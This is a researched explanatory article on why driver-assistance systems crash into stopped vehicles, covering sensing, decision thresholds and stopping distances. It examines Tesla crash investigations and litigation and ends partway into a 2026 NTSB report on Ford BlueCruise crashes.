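# What investigations of driver-assistance crashes with stationary vehicles reveal about learned-system failure

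## How a driver-assistance system deals with a stopped vehicle

A driver-assistance system uses sensors, software and controls to do part of the driving while a person stays responsible for the car. The more capable systems steer and manage speed together for long stretches of highway. Since 2016, cars running such systems have repeatedly hit fire trucks, police cars and broken-down vehicles stopped in plain view. These systems combine rules written by engineers with neural networks trained on data. It usually takes an investigation to find out which part failed, and even then it may not be possible to tell.

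### From sensor to brake

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following a larger vehicle at about 21 mph in the carpool lane of a freeway in Culver City, California. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. Three to four seconds before the crash, the larger vehicle moved one lane to the right. The Tesla's cruise control no longer detected a vehicle ahead and accelerated towards the 80 mph that the driver had set. About half a second before impact, the software detected a stationary object and sounded a warning. The automatic brakes did not come on, and the car struck the truck at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

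To brake for the fire truck, the Tesla had to complete a series of steps that is much the same in most cars. A camera detects light, and a radar detects radio echoes. Software turns these signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a type. Sensor fusion combines the camera and radar data into one estimate of what is ahead and how certain that is. A decision rule compares the certainty with a threshold. A planner picks a speed and a path, and controllers turn that choice into throttle, steering and braking. The driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time and step in if any of these steps fails.

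Several functions use this chain. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead. Lane centering steers to keep the car between the lane markings. A car that runs both together has partial automation, which is Level 2 on the 0-to-5 scale published by the engineering body SAE International. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Carmakers began selling Level 2 systems in the mid-2010s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025).

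Forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver to a hazard ahead. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes hard when a collision seems imminent and the driver has not reacted enough. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), classes both as momentary help and adaptive cruise control (ACC) as continuous help, with the driver responsible in either case. ACC and AEB can be separate systems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that a driver of the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E can switch AEB off and still use BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation.

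The last function is driver monitoring. A driver monitoring system (DMS) assesses whether the driver is attentive, using either a camera aimed at the face or a sensor that measures the force of hands on the steering wheel.

Carmakers rarely publish which of these parts they trained and which they programmed, but the usual division is fairly clear. The learned components are mostly those that interpret images, such as the neural networks that find vehicles and lane markings and, in camera-based monitoring, the software that estimates where the driver is looking. Engineers usually write the rest by hand, including following distances, timers and limits on the speed at which a function operates. Ford's monitoring system, for example, uses image analysis to detect that the driver is looking away from the road, and triggers an alert after five continuous seconds, a threshold that someone chose.

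### Separate modules or one trained model

A modular design uses a chain of separate parts to detect, fuse, decide and plan. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) points out that this makes faults easier to trace and lets engineers replace one part at a time. But a mistake in an early part can cause errors in the later ones. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

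The alternative is to train one end-to-end model that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Engineers typically fit the model to recordings of human driving first, then refine it with rewards for safe outcomes, partly in simulation. Tesla made this change in 2024 with version 12 of the product it sells as Full Self-Driving, which the driver still has to supervise. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single network replaced the thousands of lines of hand-written code in earlier versions.

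Modular and end-to-end systems leave different evidence after a crash. In a modular car, investigators may find a record that the radar detected an object, that the camera did not, and that the combined certainty was too low to trigger braking. An end-to-end model may produce no such intermediate results, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* lists poor interpretability as a particular difficulty of the approach. But the two designs differ less sharply than their names suggest. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term and notes that these systems still have internal structure. They are end-to-end because engineers train the parts together, towards the final driving behaviour.

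### Why radar struggles with things that stand still

Radar measures distance by timing a radio echo. From the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) it also measures how fast the distance to the object is changing. For an object that doesn't move, this rate depends only on the car's own speed *v* and the angle θ between the object and the direction of travel. Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RaMOD*, a paper on a research radar system, give the relation as

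*v*ᵣ ≈ −*v* cos θ

where the minus sign means that the gap is closing. Straight ahead, cos θ is 1, so a stopped fire truck approaches at the car's own speed. So does a sign, a bridge or the end of a guardrail. At 70 mph, a sign that stands 5 degrees off to the side closes at 69.7 mph. The difference from the fire truck is about 0.12 metres per second, while most automotive radars can only separate speeds that differ by about 0.25 metres per second, according to *SAFERad* (2025), another radar paper. Speed alone therefore can't tell the truck from the sign.

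Moving traffic is much easier to handle. When a car doing 70 mph follows one doing 65, it closes on that car at 5 mph but on stationary roadside objects at about 70 mph. This difference is a large part of why adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows moving vehicles so well.

The direction of an echo helps somewhat in picking out a stopped truck, but a small radar measures angle coarsely, and Fang and colleagues describe how strong echoes from static objects leak into neighbouring directions. Many car radars also measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road and a truck under it can appear in the same place. Static clutter is also common, and in one frame that Fang and colleagues show, conventional processing reduced 12.5 million radar cells to 262 points, 157 of which were static.

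Discarding radar points from static objects makes sense when the aim is to follow traffic, and *SAFERad* describes this filtering as a strategy in object detection. RaMOD masks the entire band of speeds that static objects produce. This removes parked cars along with buildings, as well as some vehicles ahead that move much more slowly than the car carrying the radar. These omissions are acceptable for RaMOD, whose purpose is to find moving road users, but they show which vehicles such a filter can miss.

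One way around the problem is to use an object's history. If a car brakes to a halt within range, the software has already tracked it in motion and can keep treating it as a vehicle, but it has no such history for a car that stopped before coming into range. Ford's software counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, a page of the 2022 Ram pickup owner's manual, similarly explains that ACC treats a stopped vehicle as a stationary object because it did not previously detect the vehicle moving.

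### What a camera adds

A camera provides evidence of what an object is, which the radar lacks. A trained network can tell the back of a truck from a sign by appearance, whether or not the truck is moving.

Distance is harder to judge because a single camera has to infer it from the object's size and position in the image. The camera system infers speed from how these change between frames. At 550 feet, a car six feet wide looks only slightly wider than the full moon. Fang and colleagues note that glare, dirt, blur and poor light make the task harder. Ford warns Mach-E owners that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night, and NHTSA reached a similar view of poorly lit roads in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025).

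Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can also delay or prevent classification. A fire truck parked diagonally fits that description, and a network trained mostly on images of the backs of ordinary cars could well be slow to recognise it. The investigators had no camera data from the Culver City crash, so they could not determine whether this happened there.

### How certain is certain enough

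The fused estimate must then pass a separate threshold for each function. In the 2014 Tesla Model S that crashed in Culver City, AEB required matching radar and camera data. On the 2022 Ford, AEB requires high confidence from the two sensors together, whereas FCW can act on radar alone, but only for moving objects. The NTSB explains that manufacturers may delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary vehicle when radar is the only evidence, because false detections of bridges and similar structures would cause unnecessary braking.

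ACC often has a simpler rule. Ford programmed it not to respond to stationary objects at high speed, because of the risk of false detections at long range. NHTSA gives the cut-off as 62 mph and above, while the NTSB gives it as above 65 mph. Other makers set much lower limits. When the target changes from a moving car to a stationary one, ACC brakes for the stationary car only below about 20 mph, according to Volvo Cars' *Change of target and automatic braking with the Adaptive Cruise Control*. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* gives the same limit. On the Ram, ACC doesn't react to stationary vehicles at any speed.

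While a rule like this applies, ACC would not slow down for a stopped car even if the vision network identified it perfectly. AEB might brake, since it follows a separate rule.

### The cut-out

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped one close in front, as happened in the Culver City crash. This combines several of the difficulties above. The lead vehicle blocks the view until late, so the system has little time to confirm that the stopped one is there. The system also has no record of the stopped vehicle moving. And the cruise control no longer has a slower vehicle to follow, so it would normally accelerate. Volvo Cars tells owners that above about 20 mph, ACC will ignore the stationary vehicle and return to the stored speed.

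### How much room a car needs

Whether a late detection is too late depends on the stopping distance:

*d* = *v* *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the time before the brakes engage, and *a* is the deceleration. The first term is the distance the car travels before it starts to slow. The second is the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

For a car like the Mach-E on a dry, level road, the NTSB assumes a deceleration of 1 g (about 32 feet per second, every second) and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. For human response times, it cites a simulator experiment in which hazards appeared just after drivers had glanced inside the car. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond, and those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds. With these values, the formula gives the following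 distances.

| Speed | Braking alone | Automatic braking (0.2 s) | Driver (1.5 s) | Driver (2 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 68 ft (21 m) | 81 ft (25 m) | 167 ft (51 m) | 200 ft (61 m) |
| 70 mph | 164 ft (50 m) | 184 ft (56 m) | 318 ft (97 m) | 369 ft (113 m) |

Raising a car's speed from 45 to 70 mph, an increase of a little over half, multiplies its braking distance by 2.4. Suppose a car at 70 mph is two seconds behind another, and the car ahead swerves one second before it would have hit a stopped truck. At that speed, the following car is three seconds, or 308 feet, from the truck. Automatic braking that began within the first second would stop it in time. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to start braking would need about ten more feet to stop, and so would also have to steer.

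These figures assume emergency braking. ACC normally brakes more gently, and at 0.3 g, for example, the braking distance from 70 mph is about 550 feet. To brake comfortably for a stopped car, the system must therefore start braking while the car is still small in the camera image, which partly explains why engineers were tempted to switch off the response to stopped cars at high speed.

Braking that starts too late to prevent a crash is still useful because it lowers the impact speed. In an NTSB example, a car traveling at 74 mph that begins emergency braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph.

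The Tesla in the Culver City crash had room to stop. It covered roughly 115 feet in its last three seconds, and even a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react can stop from 21 mph in about 60 feet. The software did not detect the truck until the car was about 22 feet away and traveling at 30 mph, too close for any brakes to stop it in time.

### Five points of failure

The response to a stopped vehicle can break down in five places.

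| Point of failure | What should happen | How it can go wrong | Learned or hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Camera and radar pick up a usable signal | Darkness, glare, another vehicle in the way | Neither: hardware and physics |
| Recognition | Software identifies a vehicle standing in the lane | Unusual shape; an echo like that of a sign | Mostly learned for cameras, mostly hand-written for radar |
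| Decision threshold | The estimate clears the bar for a warning or braking | The bar is too high, or a rule blocks any response above a set speed | Usually hand-written |
| Planning | Software chooses a speed and path that avoid the vehicle | Cruise control speeds up after a cut-out | Usually hand-written; learned in an end-to-end model |
| Human supervision | The driver notices and brakes or steers | The driver is looking away or relying on the car | A person, with monitoring that mixes both |

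A crash normally happens only when more than one of these fails. In Culver City, the software detected the truck late, the cruise control accelerated the car towards it, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

Recognition failures and threshold failures are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose a network reports 60% confidence that the shape ahead is a vehicle, but engineers require 90% before the car brakes. Either the network or the threshold can reasonably be blamed, since retraining the network or lowering the threshold might have made the car brake. The two changes can be usefully compared by how many false alarms each would cause. A fully end-to-end model may have no threshold to inspect, because recognition, threshold and planning are combined in one learned step.

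### Rare per mile, but foreseeable

Drivers rarely meet a stopped vehicle in their lane, and very few of those encounters end in a crash. The data firm Impact Research estimated that crashes with disabled vehicles in which poor visibility was probably a factor killed 566 people and injured 14,371 a year in the United States between 2016 and 2018, according to AASHTO Journal's *Study: Disabled Vehicles Contributing to Roadway Crashes*. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is one death every five to six billion miles. All US traffic crashes killed an estimated 39,345 people in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Impact Research figures cover all cars, with or without driver assistance, and leave out the far more frequent encounters in which the driver went round the stopped vehicle.

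Training data for learned components reflects ordinary driving, so it contains few examples of rare situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that models that copy human drivers can struggle with unusual cases for this reason.

Engineers must have known that cars sometimes stand still on roads. Volvo was already telling owners of its 2014 models, in Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor*, that adaptive cruise control does not brake for stationary vehicles. Safety organisations have included a stopped car in their standard braking tests for about a decade. Developers cannot list in advance every fire truck at every angle, but they can foresee this type of event, collect or simulate examples, test for it and decide what the car should do when the software is unsure.

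### Who investigates

Two federal agencies produce much of the evidence about these crashes. The NTSB investigates individual accidents, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations that it cannot enforce. It does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. NHTSA sets vehicle standards, investigates defects and can order a recall.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times for the stages of a defect case. After screening complaints and crash reports, the agency may open a preliminary evaluation, which has a target of eight months and in which it typically asks the manufacturer for data. If concerns remain, it can move to an engineering analysis, which has a target of 18 months and can include its own vehicle tests. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved to an engineering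 analysis in January 2025. A manufacturer can recall vehicles on its own initiative at any point, or NHTSA can order it to, and owners get the repair free. If there is doubt about whether a recall worked, the agency opens a recall query, which has a target of eight months. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, filed a recall in December 2025, and NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 after identifying many reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses.

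## Tesla crashes reconstructed by federal investigators and in court

Investigators reconstruct a crash from the damage, the road, the witnesses and, in recent cars, the logs kept by the car's computers. Good logs can let them order events to within a fraction of a second and determine how fast the car was going, when its software first reported an object, which alerts it gave and whether the driver touched the wheel or the pedals. Investigators can't determine from one crash how often the failure happens. They would also need to count the times the same system encountered a stopped vehicle and handled it safely, but those encounters produce no crash to investigate.

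Five early Tesla crashes are unusually well documented. The NTSB investigated four of them, and lawyers examined the fifth in a federal court in Miami. All five cars were at least partly under the control of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control (ACC) with a lane-centering function called Autosteer. Tesla has since replaced the sensors, the computers and most of the software involved in the four NTSB cases. The Culver City car had the first version of the hardware, which Tesla had stopped fitting to new cars in October 2016. These cases are poor evidence of how a current Tesla behaves, but they show in detail how several safeguards can fail within a few seconds.

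Two of the four crashes involved crossing trucks. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (NTSB, 2017) describes the first, in which a 2015 Model S hit a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. In the second, on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. Both drivers died, and neither car braked. A truck crossing straight ahead produces much the same radar signal as a parked one, because its sideways motion adds almost nothing to the closing speed. After Williston, the NTSB concluded that the driver had relied too much on Autopilot. It also called force on the steering wheel a poor measure of attention, since a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. It asked six carmakers to find a better measure, and by August 2019 all except Tesla had replied.

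### Culver City: half a second's notice

Only one of the four crashes involved a stopped vehicle. In January 2018, a Model S hit a parked fire truck in Culver City. Tesla downloaded the car's logs wirelessly and gave them to investigators on request, and the NTSB used them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Time before impact | The Tesla | The vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 seconds | Speeds up from 9 to 18 mph | A first lead vehicle, 30 to 46 feet away |
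| 7 to 4 seconds | Holds 21 mph | A second, larger one; the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 seconds | Holds 21 mph | Moves into the lane to the right |
| 3 seconds to impact | Speeds up from 21 to 31 mph | None detected |
| 0.49 seconds | Reports a stationary object and warns the driver | The fire truck |

These figures also show roughly how late the other driver moved over. Four seconds before impact, the Tesla was about 145 feet from the fire truck and 108 feet from the back of the vehicle it was following, so that vehicle was less than 40 feet from the truck. Until then, it must have hidden much of the truck. After it moved over, the software took another 2.5 to 3.5 seconds to report anything in the lane.

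The logs don't show what caused this delay. Software of this kind usually reports an object only after accepting it as real, so the logs would probably have looked the same whether the system discarded the radar echoes, failed to recognise the truck, or detected it with too little certainty.

There is much better evidence for the planning failure, in which the Tesla sped up towards 80 mph in a lane with a 65 mph limit. Engineers could have written a more cautious rule, such as holding the current speed for a few seconds after a lead vehicle swerves away, which would have helped however badly the camera performed. At a steady 21 mph, the Tesla would have covered its last 115 feet in 3.7 seconds instead of three and hit the truck with less than half the energy.

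The driver, a 47-year-old man on his way to work, told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. He saw the larger vehicle change lanes but never saw the fire truck. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone. Phone records showed no calls or texts but could not show whether he was using an app. He believed he had set the cruise control to 65 mph. He had owned the car for about six months and had not read the manual, which warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the vehicle ahead moved out of the way, especially above 50 mph. He was going less than 25 mph.

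Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the steering-wheel sensor registered the driver's hands for 78 seconds of that time. In the last 14 minutes, the car gave four visual alerts and one audible alert, but a brief touch of the wheel was enough to cancel an alert and restart the timer.

In the final 3 minutes 41 seconds, the sensor detected no hands on the wheel and the car gave no reminder, because of a hand-written rule. Above 45 mph with a vehicle ahead, the system waited three minutes before the first alert, but between 8 and 25 mph it waited ten. The car had slowed to below 25 mph in traffic, so the longer limit applied. Tesla presumably allowed the longer wait because slow crashes do less harm, and nobody was hurt in this one. But slow, dense traffic is where the vehicle in front is most likely to hide a stopped one. Tesla later cut the low-speed wait to two minutes.

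The NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to inattention and overreliance on the system, together with an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving. It also cited his use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. The report discusses the late detection and the acceleration but does not list them in its statement of probable cause. In effect, the NTSB treated trouble with stationary objects as a known limit of the technology that a supervising driver was there to cover.

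Tesla replied that its monitoring repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and locks out those who ignore the warnings. It also told Fortune (2019) that it had adjusted the intervals between warnings and that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. The safety claim is about averages over billions of miles, so it could be true even if the system handled stopped fire trucks very badly.

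### Mountain View: steering out of the lane

Two months later, on 23 March 2018, a 2017 Model X was heading south in a carpool lane on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, where an exit lane split off to the left. A gore, or paved wedge, separated the two lanes and widened until a concrete barrier began. A crash attenuator, a cushion that absorbs energy on impact, stood in front of the barrier. The car moved left into the gore and struck the attenuator at about 71 mph. The 38-year-old driver died of his injuries, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*.

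According to the speed trace in the NTSB's preliminary report, the Tesla was following another vehicle at about 65 mph eight seconds before impact. A second later it began to steer left. By four seconds before impact it was no longer following anything. Over the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 71 mph, towards the 75 mph the driver had set, and neither the car nor the driver braked.

As in Culver City, the cruise control lost the vehicle it was following and accelerated towards a stationary object, but this time the car had also steered itself into the object's path. The NTSB attributed the steering to limits in the software meant to keep the car in its lane. It also concluded that Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance functions to detect a crash attenuator. They did not detect it, so they gave no warning and did not brake. Changing a threshold would have made little difference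 if the system was not designed to detect this kind of object.

Readings from the steering-wheel sensor were more reassuring for this driver than for the one in Culver City. The sensor detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, though not in the last six, according to TechYes' *Tesla autopilot fatal crash ntsb report*, a news account of the preliminary report. Yet the NTSB concluded that he was probably distracted by a game on his phone. Evidently, the sensor can detect a driver's hands for half a minute while he pays very little attention to the road.

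In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed first that Autopilot steered the car into the gore "due to system limitations", and second that the driver was distracted and relied too much on the system. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The car hit an attenuator, or crash cushion, that no longer worked because an earlier crash had crushed it. The California Highway Patrol had not reported the damage, and the state transportation department was slow to make such repairs. The NTSB considered the repair problem serious enough to issue a separate recommendation to the state before finishing its investigation.

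### Key Largo: the lawsuit and the missing data

Most of the public evidence on the fifth crash comes from a lawsuit. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The mostly unlit, two-lane rural road ends at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the intersection at about 62 mph and hit the side of a Chevrolet Tahoe SUV parked on the far side. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing near it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

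Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Autopilot had by then played a part in more than a dozen US deaths without a significant finding of liability against the company, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and expert opinions a jury could hear. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), sets out the facts the two sides accepted and those they disputed.

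It took the plaintiffs years to get the most important data. Shortly after the crash, the car sent video and sensor records to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have this data, but a hacker they hired found it by decoding a chip from the car. Tesla later acknowledged in court that the data had been on its servers. Its lawyers conceded that the company had been clumsy but denied that it had acted improperly. In October 2025, after the trial, the judge sanctioned Tesla over its conduct in the case. Electrek's report on the sanctions uses the words "willful" and "deliberate" for that conduct.

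The investigators in Culver City had also relied on Tesla for the logs, and in that case Tesla supplied them on request. A federal agency has more leverage than a bereaved family, but in both cases the company whose product was in question held most of the evidence.

### What the car had detected

Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on roads of this type. McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster, which suspended the limit while the car kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed an alert that the cruise control would not brake, but no audible warning followed. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, and the car recorded no reason for the shutdown.

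In the meantime, the car had detected a stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The district court listed these detections among the facts not materially in dispute. Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) could both operate at up to 90 mph, but neither activated.

The plaintiffs' two main experts both relied on an "augmented" video that showed what the software had detected. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who also used the logs, argued that if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid hitting the Tahoe or at least to hit it much more slowly. Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, argued that the car had clearly detected something abnormal and malfunctioned by doing nothing.

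The evidence supports their claim about timing reasonably well. At one point the video marked the stop sign as 61 metres (201 feet) ahead, and in a later re-enactment Tesla's own expert placed the Tahoe about 138 feet beyond the sign. If that layout is right, the car was almost 340 feet from the Tahoe at that point, or 3.7 seconds away. Under the NTSB's braking figures, a driver who takes two seconds to respond can stop from 62 mph in about 330 feet, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. McGee had his head down and might have needed longer, but even late braking would have reduced the impact. When Autopilot shut off, the car was about 150 feet from the Tahoe, which was too close for a driver to stop but just over the roughly 147 feet that automatic braking needs at full force.

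Both experts were more cautious about why the car did nothing. Moore never firmly concluded that AEB should have triggered. He thought the likely reasons it did not were the angle of the Tahoe, visual noise, the lighting, the car's speed and a lack of information about lanes and free space. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed AEB or AEB had failed on its own. The plaintiffs called the relationship between Autopilot and AEB "opaque".

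Tesla answered that it had designed the two functions to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not with the side of a parked one. It also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have done better. Its expert, Ryan Harrington, tested a Mercedes-Benz, a Subaru and a Volvo from that model year. In the most elaborate test, a robot drove each car at night towards a black 2010 Tahoe parked behind road signs, with a red light flashing overhead.

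The judge let the jury hear about the night-time tests but excluded daylight runs at 25 mph towards the rear of a target, which had little in common with the crash. The night tests were also incomplete, because Harrington left the cars' driver assistance switched off. Tesla considered this true to the crash, since McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee had not pressed it further. The judge left the jury to decide whether the software was still planning the car's speed or only its steering.

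### Did it see the SUV and fail to act?

The logs support, in a narrow sense, the plaintiffs' claim that the car saw the Tahoe and did not act. The software had registered the SUV, so sensing had not failed completely. In the Culver City crash, by contrast, the log contains no stationary object until the last half second, so it is fair to say that the car did not detect the object in time.

But a mark on the video proves only that the software registered an object, and possibly that it recognised a vehicle. It doesn't prove that the software placed the Tahoe in the car's path or assigned enough certainty to brake. Cummings listed a "minivan" among the objects that the car had detected. If that was the Tahoe, the network got the type of vehicle wrong, but braking requires it only to recognise a vehicle, not to identify the type. Proving the rest would require a record of when the software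 first marked the Tahoe, the certainty it assigned and the path it predicted for the car. The 61 metres is the distance to a stop sign, which is not an obstacle, and McGee knew that his car would not stop for stop signs.

The car's predicted path may have mattered most. On a highway it makes sense to ignore vehicles outside the lane, because otherwise a car would brake for everything on the shoulder. At a T-intersection the lane ends, so a vehicle parked straight ahead is not in any lane, and a rule written for highways could make the car ignore it even though a collision was certain. This is an inference, but it fits Moore's point about missing lane information.

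It also fits Tesla's own account, since a system designed to respond only to vehicles ahead in its lane will detect some things and not act on them. Tesla's lawyers made a similar point when they said the plaintiffs had not shown how detection would lead to action in this car. On this reading, the failure lay mainly in a decision rule that engineers had chosen, and more training images of parked SUVs would not have fixed it. But Moore also mentioned visual noise and poor light, so the network may instead have detected the Tahoe with low certainty, and the threshold may have filtered out the detection as intended.

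If engineers chose the rule, they may have had good reasons. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, argues that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would cause more braking for phantom threats and so more rear-end collisions. This is a serious argument against emergency braking at the first sign of the Tahoe, but a much weaker one against sounding a warning, because a false warning does far less harm than a false stop.

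Tesla had sometimes made stronger claims about the technology. In September 2016, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said braking would work even if the vision system could not identify an object: "it just knows that there's something dense that it is going to hit". There is no evidence that McGee heard this, but he testified that he expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car.

### The driver and the road

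The plaintiffs had stronger evidence on supervision. When a driver ignored three warnings, Autopilot gave a "strikeout" and was disabled for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He learned to get around them by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, which took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the night of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another.

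Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a quicker hands-off alert would have changed nothing. That is a good answer to a complaint about timing, but the sensor was still a poor measure of attention, because it registered an attentive driver while McGee felt around on the floor for his phone. The NTSB had warned about this weakness after the Williston crash. Cummings argued that a camera aimed at the driver's face would have monitored attention better.

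Moore proposed locking drivers out of Autopilot for a week after a strikeout. Tesla objected that this rule would have changed the days on which strikeouts occurred, so nobody could say whether Autopilot would have been off that evening. The judge found the objection persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh. She also noted that Tesla had since adopted a similar suspension policy.

The other complaint was that the car allowed Autosteer on Card Sound Road, although Tesla's manual said the feature was for highways and limited-access roads. The car had data on its location and the class of road, and it used the road class to cap the speed. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to the roads it was designed for. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it was a hands-off system, and that industry guidance let drivers decide when to use a hands-on system.

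Cummings cited the manual as stating that Tesla would label only barriers on or near freeways and highways for the vision software to recognise. A network learns from labelled examples, so on other roads it could be effectively unable to detect some obstacles. The court allowed this opinion. It applies better to the road's end than to the Tahoe, which the car did detect.

None of this shows that McGee would have stopped if Autopilot had been unavailable. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone anyway, and other drivers have run that stop sign without Autopilot. McGee admitted that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. The plaintiffs argued that drivers take such risks more readily when they believe the car will make up for their inattention. NHTSA later investigated Autopilot and reached a similar view of its weak controls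 on driver attention. The plaintiffs' argument is plausible as a general pattern but very hard to prove for an individual driver.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury considered two claims, design defect and failure to warn. The judge had dismissed claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, according to the legal research service Midpage (2025). Under one of Florida's tests for defective design, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs therefore did not have to explain why the software had failed to brake, or show that a better design existed.

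In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. The fault percentages are a judgment about responsibility that nobody could derive from the logs. The NTSB's statements of probable cause list several factors without dividing blame among them.

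Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. She refused in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the three features the plaintiffs wanted were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera pointed at the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. It also argues that ordinary buyers would not have expected these features, and that making Tesla pay for omitting them would discourage companies from offering safety technology at all.

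The punitive damages may be more vulnerable than the finding of fault. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If the court set the limit at three times Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million, and the finding that Tesla was partly at fault would stand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

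## The 2026 federal report on two Ford BlueCruise crashes

In the Culver City case, nobody could say what the Tesla's camera and radar had detected before the software reported the fire truck. Evidence of that kind became public in March 2026, when the NTSB reported on two crashes of 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es that killed three people. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, when they hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph in early 2024. One of the Fords had saved two seconds of sensor data, and no other public account of such a failure is as detailed.

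### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was traveling east at 74.7 mph in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit is 70 mph. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. The Ford hit it from behind without braking or steering, and the Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment. That may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

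Conditions were fairly good for a night-time crash. The road was straight, lit and dry, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The line of sight to the Honda was clear for 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda, she estimated 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, so the NTSB ruled out a cut-out. Under the NTSB's braking assumptions, automatic braking had to begin about 208 feet from the Honda, or 1.9 seconds before impact. The Ford had a clear view of the Honda for at least three seconds before that point, and possibly ten.

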